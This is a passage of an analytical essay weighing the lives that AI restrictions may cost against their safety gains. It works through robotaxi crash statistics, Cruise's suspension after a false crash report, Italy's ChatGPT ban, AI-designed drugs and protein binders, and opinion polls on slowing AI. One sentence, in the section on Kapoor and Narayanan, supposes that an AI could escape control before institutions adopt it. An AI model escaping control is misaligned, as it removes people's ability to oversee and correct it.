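Subtracting Waymo's rate from the human rate gives 3.1 injury crashes avoided per million miles. The table shows how this changes with less favourable assumptions.

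| Assumption | Human rate | Waymo rate | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures | 3.77 | 0.67 | 3.1 |
| Waymo is only 68% better, as in the IIHS study | 3.77 | 1.21 | 2.6 |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| Both changes | 2.56 | 0.82 | 1.7 |

In an earlier update, Waymo said its cars were driving more than four million miles a week. At that rate they would prevent 7 to 12 injury crashes a week, so taking them all off the road for a year would lead to roughly 360 to 650 more of these crashes.

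These figures assume that an average human would otherwise have driven the same distance. The benefit is smaller if some passengers would have taken a bus, or if robotaxis add many empty miles. The calculation also works only while robotaxis are rare. Waymo counts each vehicle in a crash separately, so if every car were driverless, the method would count one prevented two-car crash twice.

Even by the lowest figure, a long, general ban on cars like Waymo's would cause a real loss. That doesn't mean every restriction on a robotaxi company has harmed people, because some companies' cars are safer than others and a restriction may cover only a small part of a company's operations.

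### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

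California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Officials said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety, partly because the video they first saw ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account of the video, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report that left out the dragging.

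Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country and never reopened its driverless taxi service. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the business, blaming the cost of expansion and growing competition.

The immediate loss was probably small. Before the crash, Cruise was driving roughly a million driverless miles a month. If its cars had been as safe as Waymo's are now, suspending them would have led to about three more injury crashes a month, and there is little reason to think they were that safe. The longer-term loss could be greater, since Cruise had planned to expand quickly and its closure removed a competitor. But Waymo kept operating in San Francisco and has since driven tens of millions of miles in the area.

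Suspending Cruise's permits also protected honest reporting, which injury counts don't measure. Regulators can allow an imperfect product onto public roads only if its maker reports accurately what goes wrong. If Cruise had kept its permits after withholding the most important fact about a crash, other companies would have had less reason to be honest. RAND's argument for early release depends on engineers and officials learning from mistakes, which they can't do if a company hides them.

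### Waymo loses the freeways

On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another appeared to try to get past police holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site had involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

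Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May, after several cars drove into closed sections of road, and resumed them in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The DMV acted in November because the cars made the same kind of mistake after Waymo had tried to correct it.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's safety record with the DMV's order. The two are compatible, because a car can be excellent at junctions and still fail to recognise a closed lane. The 82 per cent figure covers only surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison.

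If, for illustration, freeways made up a tenth of Waymo's four million weekly miles, and its cars prevented as many injuries per mile there as on city streets, suspending freeway driving everywhere would lead to about one extra injury crash a week. The real number is probably lower, since freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile. Continuing to drive on freeways risks a car hitting a road crew at high speed, which could kill several people at once and perhaps lead to a much wider ban.

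So the order's safety benefit probably outweighed the delay it caused, at least for the first few weeks. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo also chose to stop freeway rides in the other states, so the DMV isn't responsible for the whole delay.

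The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, which is better than an arbitrary end date. But if officials kept asking for more proof after the cars had stopped entering construction zones, the restriction could start to do more harm than good.

### Italy turns off ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train the system. The ban ended late that month, after OpenAI responded with measures that included an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

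The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's chatbot ban as a natural experiment, because it came suddenly and didn't apply to neighbouring countries. They measured how Italian programmers' work changed after the ban, then subtracted the change among programmers in other countries over the same days. The difference is the effect of the ban, provided the two groups' work would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

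In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian users with Austrian and French ones, about 8,000 in total. They reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT and then recovered.

The 50 per cent fall in output refers to releases, the finished versions of a program that others can download. On an average day only about 2.4 per cent of users with a listed employer or other organisation published one, and the ban cut this by about 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained roughly 960 such Italians, so the fall amounts to about two dozen fewer releases. Broader measures of their activity showed no statistically significant change, and neither did any measure for users without a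 listed organisation.

Many Italians also looked for ways round the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-block part of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost time setting up these tools, which would explain why their work recovered so soon.

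A larger study replaced this one a year later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and examined four working days on each side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on how much people produced, but Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and other tasks that people list for a project.

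The results differed with experience, which Kreitmeir and Raschky judged by the age of a person's GitHub account. Users who had joined before 2017 closed fewer issues. Newer users became more productive, and were about 10 per cent more likely to do some work on GitHub in the two working days after the ban. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes newer users proposed. This may be because ChatGPT had been distracting newer users or giving them bad code. The 2024 paper cites a test in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and people missed the errors 39 per cent of the time.

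Anyone who cites the 50 per cent fall as evidence of the harm from banning AI should therefore mention the later, larger study. But that study isn't good evidence that bans are harmless. It covers less than a week, during which GitHub's own AI coding assistant was still available and anyone with a VPN could keep using ChatGPT. AI systems have also become far better at programming since 2023, so an effective ban today would probably do much more damage.

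### Apps that disappeared

Data protection rules can restrict AI and other software without banning any product. The best-known estimate of their harm concerns phone apps after the European Union (EU) began to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. In their model of the market, people's benefit from apps eventually falls by about a third.

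A count of apps doesn't measure how much people used them, and many of the apps that left had few users. Removing an app that secretly sold people's locations may be a success for a privacy law. The study doesn't estimate the value of the privacy people gained. Google was also tightening its own rules for apps in 2018, which makes it harder to isolate the law's effect.

The fall in new apps is more worrying, because developers can't easily tell in advance which ones will become popular. If one new app in a thousand becomes a great success, a law that reduces the number of new apps from 100,000 to 50,000 deprives users of 50 great successes, provided the missing apps would have been as good as the rest. If the law mostly discourages careless developers, users lose fewer. Janssen and her colleagues' result is serious evidence that regulation can prevent useful products from existing, but it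 can't show whether the law was a mistake overall.

There seems to be no comparable estimate yet for the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. Its rules take effect in stages, with bans on a few uses from February 2025 and duties for makers of general-purpose models from that August. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The lack of a single starting date like Italy's makes it hard to separate the law's effects from other changes in AI. Forecasts of what it will cost businesses can't replace measurement, because they depend on assumptions about how companies will respond.

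Some visible delays to AI products in Europe came from laws other than the AI Act, so they are not evidence against the Act. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, because of questions about privacy. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed EU competition rules.

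### Why frontier AI is harder to judge

The effects of these restrictions can be measured because there are comparison groups. French programmers could still use ChatGPT when Italy blocked it, and Waymo's cars can be compared with human drivers on the same streets. A worldwide pause in training frontier models would leave no such group. The products it delayed might not exist yet, so there would be no earlier usage data from which to estimate what people had lost.

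The harms from robotaxis were limited, as they were with medicines and reactors. Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, and its engineers could study each one and change the software. Waymo's success is weak evidence about how to release a system whose first serious failure might kill millions.

Slowing frontier AI would not necessarily sacrifice the benefits measured here either. A pause in training frontier models could leave every Waymo on the road, preventing the same seven to 12 injury crashes a week. To attribute those injuries to the pause, a critic would have to show that better driving software depends on the delayed models.

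## Whether slower frontier AI would delay cures

The claim that slowing AI kills people rests mostly on medicine, because disease kills far more people than car crashes do. It assumes that frontier models will produce cures, and that delaying the models by a year would delay the cures by a year too. No general-purpose model has yet designed a drug that doctors can prescribe, so nobody can check either assumption against a completed example. The evidence so far is a detailed forecast, some laboratory results, and a drug now in its final trials that came from an older kind of AI.

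### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which contains his prediction about cancer, gives the fullest version of the forecast. It describes what might follow "powerful AI", a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". He guesses that such a system would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

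Amodei doesn't think intelligence alone is enough, since a cleverer scientist is little help to a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow. So he asks how much being smarter would help with each task, and calls this the *marginal returns to intelligence*. In biology, he thinks the main limits are poor data, slow experiments and the complexity of the body, followed by the rules and paperwork of clinical trials.

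Amodei still expects high returns, because he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of them, on small budgets, and years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He concludes that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

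The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks. Many other ideas looked just as promising and failed, and biologists needed experiments to tell them apart, even if it is easy to see in hindsight which idea only needed someone clever to pursue it. The same people may also keep making discoveries partly because success brings them money and good students.

In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. If AI kept improving, progress would be faster than he forecasts, and a delay would do more harm. Amodei answers that extra intelligence helps less and less once other things are in short supply.

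Amodei's argument about clinical trials is one of the better parts of his essay. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. Amodei points to the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks they could approve very effective drugs in about a year.

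A small trial can easily miss rare harms, though, and a one-year trial can't show a drug's effects over twenty years. Those long-term effects matter for the anti-ageing treatments that Amodei hopes for.

### A drug designed before ChatGPT

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. About five million people have the disease, and they live three to four years after diagnosis on average, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a page from PUMCH, a Beijing hospital that helped run the drug's trial. Insilico used AI to predict that blocking an enzyme called TNIK would reduce the scarring, then to design a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical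 models*.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 Chinese patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The researchers measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. On average, this volume rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo.

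That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. The true average change on the placebo could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76, and the quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Promising early results often don't hold up. For example, Recursion, another company that finds drugs with AI, tested one for a brain disorder in 62 people and dropped it in 2025 when longer follow-up didn't confirm the first signs of benefit.

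Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The company calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had yet got through phase 3.

Larger safety trials of rentosertib in healthy volunteers began in early 2022, and the drug took more than four years from then to reach phase 3. Even if AI had designed the molecule instantly, patients would have got it at most 18 months sooner. A pause in training large general models would not have delayed the drug, because Insilico used its own specialised software and the safety trials began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

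The current lack of phase 3 drugs designed with general models doesn't show that the models are useless for finding drugs. Insilico's drug took about 30 months to get from the start of the project to human testing, and around seven years in total to reach phase 3. At the same pace, a project that began today with the best general model would reach phase 3 in about 2033. We should therefore expect no such drugs yet, whether or not the models are good at designing them.

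### General models and specialised ones

Specialised tools offer a way to pursue cures while frontier AI slows down. AlphaFold, the protein tool that Pierson thinks researchers underuse, can't write an essay or break into a computer network, so a limit on the largest general models could leave it and its successors unrestricted.

Small models can also be very good at biology. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that matched or beat larger specialised models on many protein tasks. It also did better than two general models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, though both date from early 2025.

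Newer general models are doing work that used to require specialised ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary computer code. A laboratory tested 322 small proteins meant to stick to five targets in the body, and 35 did. More than half of those 35 stuck to the same target.

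Claude has done similar work by using specialised design software. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes giving two of Anthropic's models a list of targets, instructions and a computing budget. The models chose where on each target the proteins should bind, installed free design software, ran it for a day or two and picked the best results, without human help on any design decision. They found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results.

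| Designer | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, with specialised models writing the sequences and choosing candidates | 11% |
| RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023 | 19% |
| Claude, running specialised software | 27% |
| Latent-X, a specialised model from 2025 | 10–64%, depending on the target |

The RFdiffusion figure is from its original paper, as quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), and the last row is from *Latent-X* (2025). The targets and tests differed, so the table is only a rough guide. It suggests that a general model is currently most useful for its ability to use the specialised tools expertly and without tiring.

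The gap between specialised and general models may not last. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required shape, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent for the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. OpenAI also sells GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that uses GPT-5.5's skills in coding and handling software (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*). If specialised models are increasingly built on general ones, slowing the general models will also slow the specialised ones.

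But better designs don't necessarily bring a drug much closer. At an 11 per cent success rate, a laboratory needs to test about nine designs to find one that binds, and at 27 per cent it needs to test about four. Since laboratories test hundreds at a time, the difference saves money but hardly any time. Binding is also an early step. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results, notes that the proteins have yet to be tested for stability, safety and activity in the body.

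Anthropic's experiment also suggests that researchers could still get more from existing models. When Claude worked on 14 targets at once, the success rate was 22.6 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 26.7 per cent with Mythos Preview, from Anthropic's most powerful line of models. When Mythos Preview had a whole day and up to $10,000 of computing for each target, its rate rose to 35.1 per cent. The extra time and computing improved the results about twice as much as switching models did. The targets in the two setups weren't quite identical, and a model from a year later might make a much bigger difference than Mythos Preview did. Still, a pause in training new models would leave laboratories free to use the current ones far more heavily.

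Amodei could fairly reply that designing a protein that sticks to a known target is a much smaller job than what he predicted, which was an AI that would plan research, run experiments and invent new methods. If existing models can't do that work, the future models that a slowdown would postpone are the ones that matter. So a slowdown would delay cures more if critics are right that today's AI is too weak to cure anything than if others are right that it is already good enough.

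### Where the years go

In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. A perfect AI could have saved two days of design, but the rest of the time went on testing and production. However, the design took only two days because researchers had spent years learning how to stabilise the relevant protein and carry genetic instructions into cells. Amodei expects AI to speed up such research, so both sides can cite the vaccine as an example.

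Approved drugs can also take years to reach the people who need them. Drugs that cure more than 95 per cent of the hepatitis C patients who take them have been on sale for over a decade, yet around 50 million people still had the disease in 2022. Many don't know they have it, or live in countries with few clinics. Amodei thinks medicines generally reach people once they exist, which is truer of rich countries than of poor ones.

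Hospitals can be slow to adopt AI, sometimes for good reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt AI decades after its invention.

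Kapoor and Narayanan have since applied this view to more powerful AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine the pace of change. They criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and give Amodei's compressed century as an example. That is a little unfair, since his essay discusses the obstacles at length. His main disagreement with them is about how quickly a very capable AI would find ways around those obstacles.

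Kapoor and colleagues make the same complaint about some of the industry's fiercest critics, who also treat the speed of AI as what matters most. If they are right, a pause would save fewer people from sudden upheaval than its supporters hope and deprive fewer patients of cures than its opponents fear. Their argument is much less reassuring about accidents and misuse, because an AI could escape control or help someone make a weapon before hospitals had adopted it.

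### A ten-year drug and a one-year slowdown

Developing a drug often takes more than ten years. Suppose one drug needs four years of laboratory work, then six years of trials and approval. A new AI model that doubled the speed of the laboratory work, but couldn't shorten the trials or approval, would cut the total from ten years to eight if it were available from the start. If the model came out a year late, the first year of laboratory work would proceed at the normal speed and the remaining three years' worth would take a year and a half, so patients would get the drug six months later.

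One possibility is that nobody can begin without the new model, perhaps because no existing tool can find the right target. The slowdown then delays the start of the project by a year, and the drug arrives after nine years instead of eight.

Researchers may instead be able to start with the tools they have. In the first year they do a quarter of the laboratory work. The new model then arrives, and they finish the remaining three years' work in a year and a half. Including the trials, the drug takes eight and a half years instead of eight, so a one-year slowdown delays it by six months.

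If a new AI model would make the laboratory work on a drug *k* times as fast, each year that a slowdown holds back the model delays the drug by 1 − 1/*k* years, provided that the work is still going on when the model arrives.

| Speed of laboratory work with the new model | Model on time | Model a year late | Delay to the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 9.2 years | 9.4 years | 2.4 months |
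| Twice as fast | 8 years | 8.5 years | 6 months |
| Ten times as fast | 6.4 years | 7.3 years | 10.8 months |

If a drug is discovered a year later and still needs six years of trials, it reaches patients a year later. The length of trials is therefore no reason to think that slowing AI would be harmless, though people often cite it as one.

The trials do change which patients the delay would affect. In this example, any drug that will reach patients in the next six years has already finished its laboratory work, so a slowdown that began today could not affect it. People who are dying now would lose nothing, unless better AI would also have sped up the trials. Amodei thinks it might, for example by producing animal and cell experiments that predict human results more accurately.

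The number of trials can also limit how many new drugs patients get. Trials are expensive, and companies shelve some drugs because they can't afford to test them. Suppose the industry can start testing 500 drugs a year and one in ten succeeds. Each year's trials then produce 50 new drugs. If AI only produced more candidates of the same quality, that number would stay the same, and slowing AI wouldn't deprive patients of any new drugs.

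But if better AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, patients would get 100 new drugs instead of 50, without any trial running faster. A slowdown would postpone those extra 50 drugs. This is the best answer to the bottleneck argument, because the choice of which drugs to test matters more when trials are scarce. There is not much sign yet that AI has raised the success rate. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI did better than usual in phase 1, which mainly tests safety. But about 40 per cent passed phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is about the normal rate. The sample was small, and nearly all of those drugs came from software much weaker than today's.

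So *T* in the opening formula should be the delay to the cures, which can be much shorter than the delay to AI. Multiplying the length of a pause by the number of people who die each day gives the correct toll only if the two delays are equal and AI would have prevented every death. If a model doubles the speed of research, the 90-day wait that Amodei proposed would delay the drug by 45 days.

Even so, the loss might not be small. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year. If Amodei is right that AI could eventually prevent 95 per cent of those deaths, a six-month delay in reaching that point would result in over four million more deaths. People who find his forecast plausible should take that number seriously even if they support a slowdown. The bottleneck argument can reduce that number by half or more, but only people who doubt that the cures are coming can treat it as negligible.

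### Shortening the trials

Kapoor and colleagues, who are critical of AI forecasts, object that people tend to mention clinical trials to end the conversation. They would rather ask how to make trials faster, for instance by finding out what prevents companies from replacing some tests with computer simulations and how regulators could work differently. Amodei, who makes such forecasts, also thinks that trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy.

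In the example, cutting a year from the trials makes the drug available a year sooner, while getting the new model a year earlier makes the drug available six months sooner if researchers could have started without the model. Faster trials would also help people waiting for drugs already in testing, including rentosertib, and for drugs developed without AI. Someone who mainly wants cures soon therefore has at least as much reason to campaign for faster trials as to campaign about AI regulation. The studies of drug approval suggest starting by hiring more reviewers and loosening standards for the deadliest diseases.

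A government could offset a slowdown this way. If it delayed frontier AI by a year and cut six months from the trials, patients in the example would still get the drug on the original date. Opponents of the slowdown would answer that having both shorter trials and faster AI would be better for patients, and they would be right, provided the faster AI was safe.

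## What surveys say about trading speed for safety

Häggström, a critic of Bostrom, wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched superintelligence. Nobody has held a global vote, but pollsters have asked Americans and Australians whether they would accept slower AI development in return for more safety, and most respondents said yes. Few of the questions included what people might lose by waiting.

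### Too fast for most Americans

The best poll since the September 2026 calls for a slowdown comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said it was developing too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans, even though Trump had just refused to slow it down.

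The companies' appeal doesn't seem to have changed many minds. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent already held that view in February. The two polls aren't quite comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's sample said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll said the pace was too fast, too slow or about right. Without the unsure group, Pew's figure would be 75 per cent.

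CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about its scientific advances.

Pew also asks each year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in August that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June, 52 per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent felt both equally. Nearly all the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when concern rose from 38 to 52 per cent. The figure has hardly moved since then, although AI has improved a great deal. The question is a poor guide to opinion about frontier AI, since a parent who dislikes chatbots in schools and a person who fears extinction would give the same answer.

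People in other countries are often less worried than Americans. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked the same question in 25 countries. In the median country 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with half of Americans, and in South Korea only 16 per cent were. Many people in these countries were equally concerned and excited, so low concern doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm. The survey also didn't cover China, whose public matters most to the argument about a race.

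### When the question mentions a cost

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology, asked Americans to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Respondents could say that the government should keep its safety and security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly," or that AI should be developed as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. This is a somewhat harder question than whether AI is moving too fast, because each option states a drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 per cent chose the rules, including 79 per cent of Republicans.

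Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a survey question that came closer to the delay argument because it mentioned breakthroughs. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes a question, put to 1,509 American adults, that did not mention any drawback of a pause.

| Poll | Choice | For caution | For speed, or against a pause | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
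| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Go slowly and get AI right the first time even if that delays breakthroughs, or go fast even if that means mistakes | 77% | 23% | None reported |

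Among people who took a side, 80 per cent chose caution in the Verasight poll, 90 per cent in Gallup's and 77 per cent in the Axios Harris poll. So mentioning a cost made little difference, but the questions differ in too many other ways to show why. For example, a pause is a bigger step than keeping some rules. Gallup and Axios Harris also named a cost of going fast, and few people will choose an option that mentions mistakes. "Breakthroughs" is also an abstract word, and a question about patients who would die during the delay might get quite different answers.

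A good test would randomly assign people to hear about either a two-year pause or a two-year pause that would probably delay new cancer drugs by a year. Any difference between the two groups' answers beyond chance would come from mentioning the drug delay. Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI.

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults for *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Before giving their opinion on each proposal, respondents read the best arguments for and against it, which experts from both sides had checked. The university reports that many people accepted that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported all five proposals for regulating AI within the United States. This is better evidence than the shorter polls because respondents had read the objection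 first. It is weaker evidence about support for a pause, which would probably cause a longer delay.

The public seems to care less about the race with China than the White House does. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. But people could rate every goal as important without giving up any of them. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent wanted America to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent must have wanted both this lead and the safety rules.

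### A ten-year delay, or 20 more years of life

An Australian survey of 933 people comes closest to asking Bostrom's question (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. In answer to another question, about half refused to accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

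The first question describes the danger that a delay would remove, while the second describes what people could gain by taking a risk. The share choosing caution falls from 80 per cent on the first to about half on the second. Some of that fall is reasonable, because the second risk is much smaller. But it also suggests that fewer people might choose caution on the first question if it described the benefits they would have to wait for.

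We can use the opening formula to check whether these answers make sense. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves about 370 million of the people now alive, on average. A ten-year delay would lose more lives than that only if AI could save over 37 million a year, which is more than half of all annual deaths. For a 50-year delay, the threshold is about 7.4 million a year. Someone who believes AI will soon prevent 95 per cent of cancer deaths should therefore reject the 50-year delay, unless they also care about future generations.

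Refusing the 1 per cent risk is harder to justify by arithmetic. A person with 40 years left who accepted it in exchange for 20 extra years would gain about 19 years of life on average. On Bostrom's simplest test, those 20 years would justify a risk of up to 33 per cent. Häggström guessed that an average person would probably refuse even a 1 per cent risk for a much longer life than this, and the survey somewhat supports his guess.

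The people who refused may not have believed they would get the 20 years. They may have thought nobody should gamble with other people's lives, or cared about their descendants. Some may have said no just because they saw the word "catastrophe". These reasons have very different implications, and we can't tell from the percentages which ones people had.

People also say they want more safety than they insist on in practice. In the same survey, 94 per cent of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Yet most Australians travel in cars, which are far less safe than commercial flights.

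### Older people want more caution

Polls show that older Americans favour caution about AI more than younger ones do, although Bostrom's reasoning implies that people who are old or sick should be in more of a hurry than the young and healthy. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 79 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI was advancing too quickly, more than in any other age group. Fox News found that 84 per cent of voters in that age group considered AI regulation urgent, compared with 69 per cent of those under 30.

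These poll results don't refute Bostrom, because he was calculating what would lengthen people's lives and the questions don't mention longer life. A 75-year-old who expects AI to bring scams but no cures has no reason to want it sooner. Still, the polls don't support the claim that older people are impatient for faster AI.

No poll seems to compare sick people with healthy ones on this question. A useful one would ask people with advanced cancer, and healthy people of the same age, what risk of catastrophe they would accept for an effective treatment within two years. Without such a poll, both sides rely on individual patients such as Emma Pierson.

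### AI researchers disagree about the pace

Researchers are much less united than the public. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress.

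Depending on the question's wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of the researchers also gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A researcher can believe this and still want faster progress, perhaps because they expect enormous benefits or doubt that slowing down would make AI safer.

Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. That is a fair objection to treating the risk estimates as measurements, but it matters less for the question about pace, where researchers said what they wanted.

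These answers are now three years old, and most later expert surveys have asked about danger instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks but did not vote on how fast AI should develop. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) did ask experts and American voters whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it or pause it indefinitely. The voters wanted slower progress than the experts did.

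Expert opinion may have changed a great deal since then, because AI has changed so much. In July 2026, 1,134 AI lab employees petitioned the government to prepare for pacing AI development. This shows that many insiders are worried, but we can't tell from a petition what share of their colleagues agree.

Survey results also depend on which experts a survey reaches. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps learning about safety would make them worry more, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to study it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a more extreme case. People at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared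 with 5 per cent from the researchers in the 2023 survey, who were asked a very similar question.

### Who asks, and how

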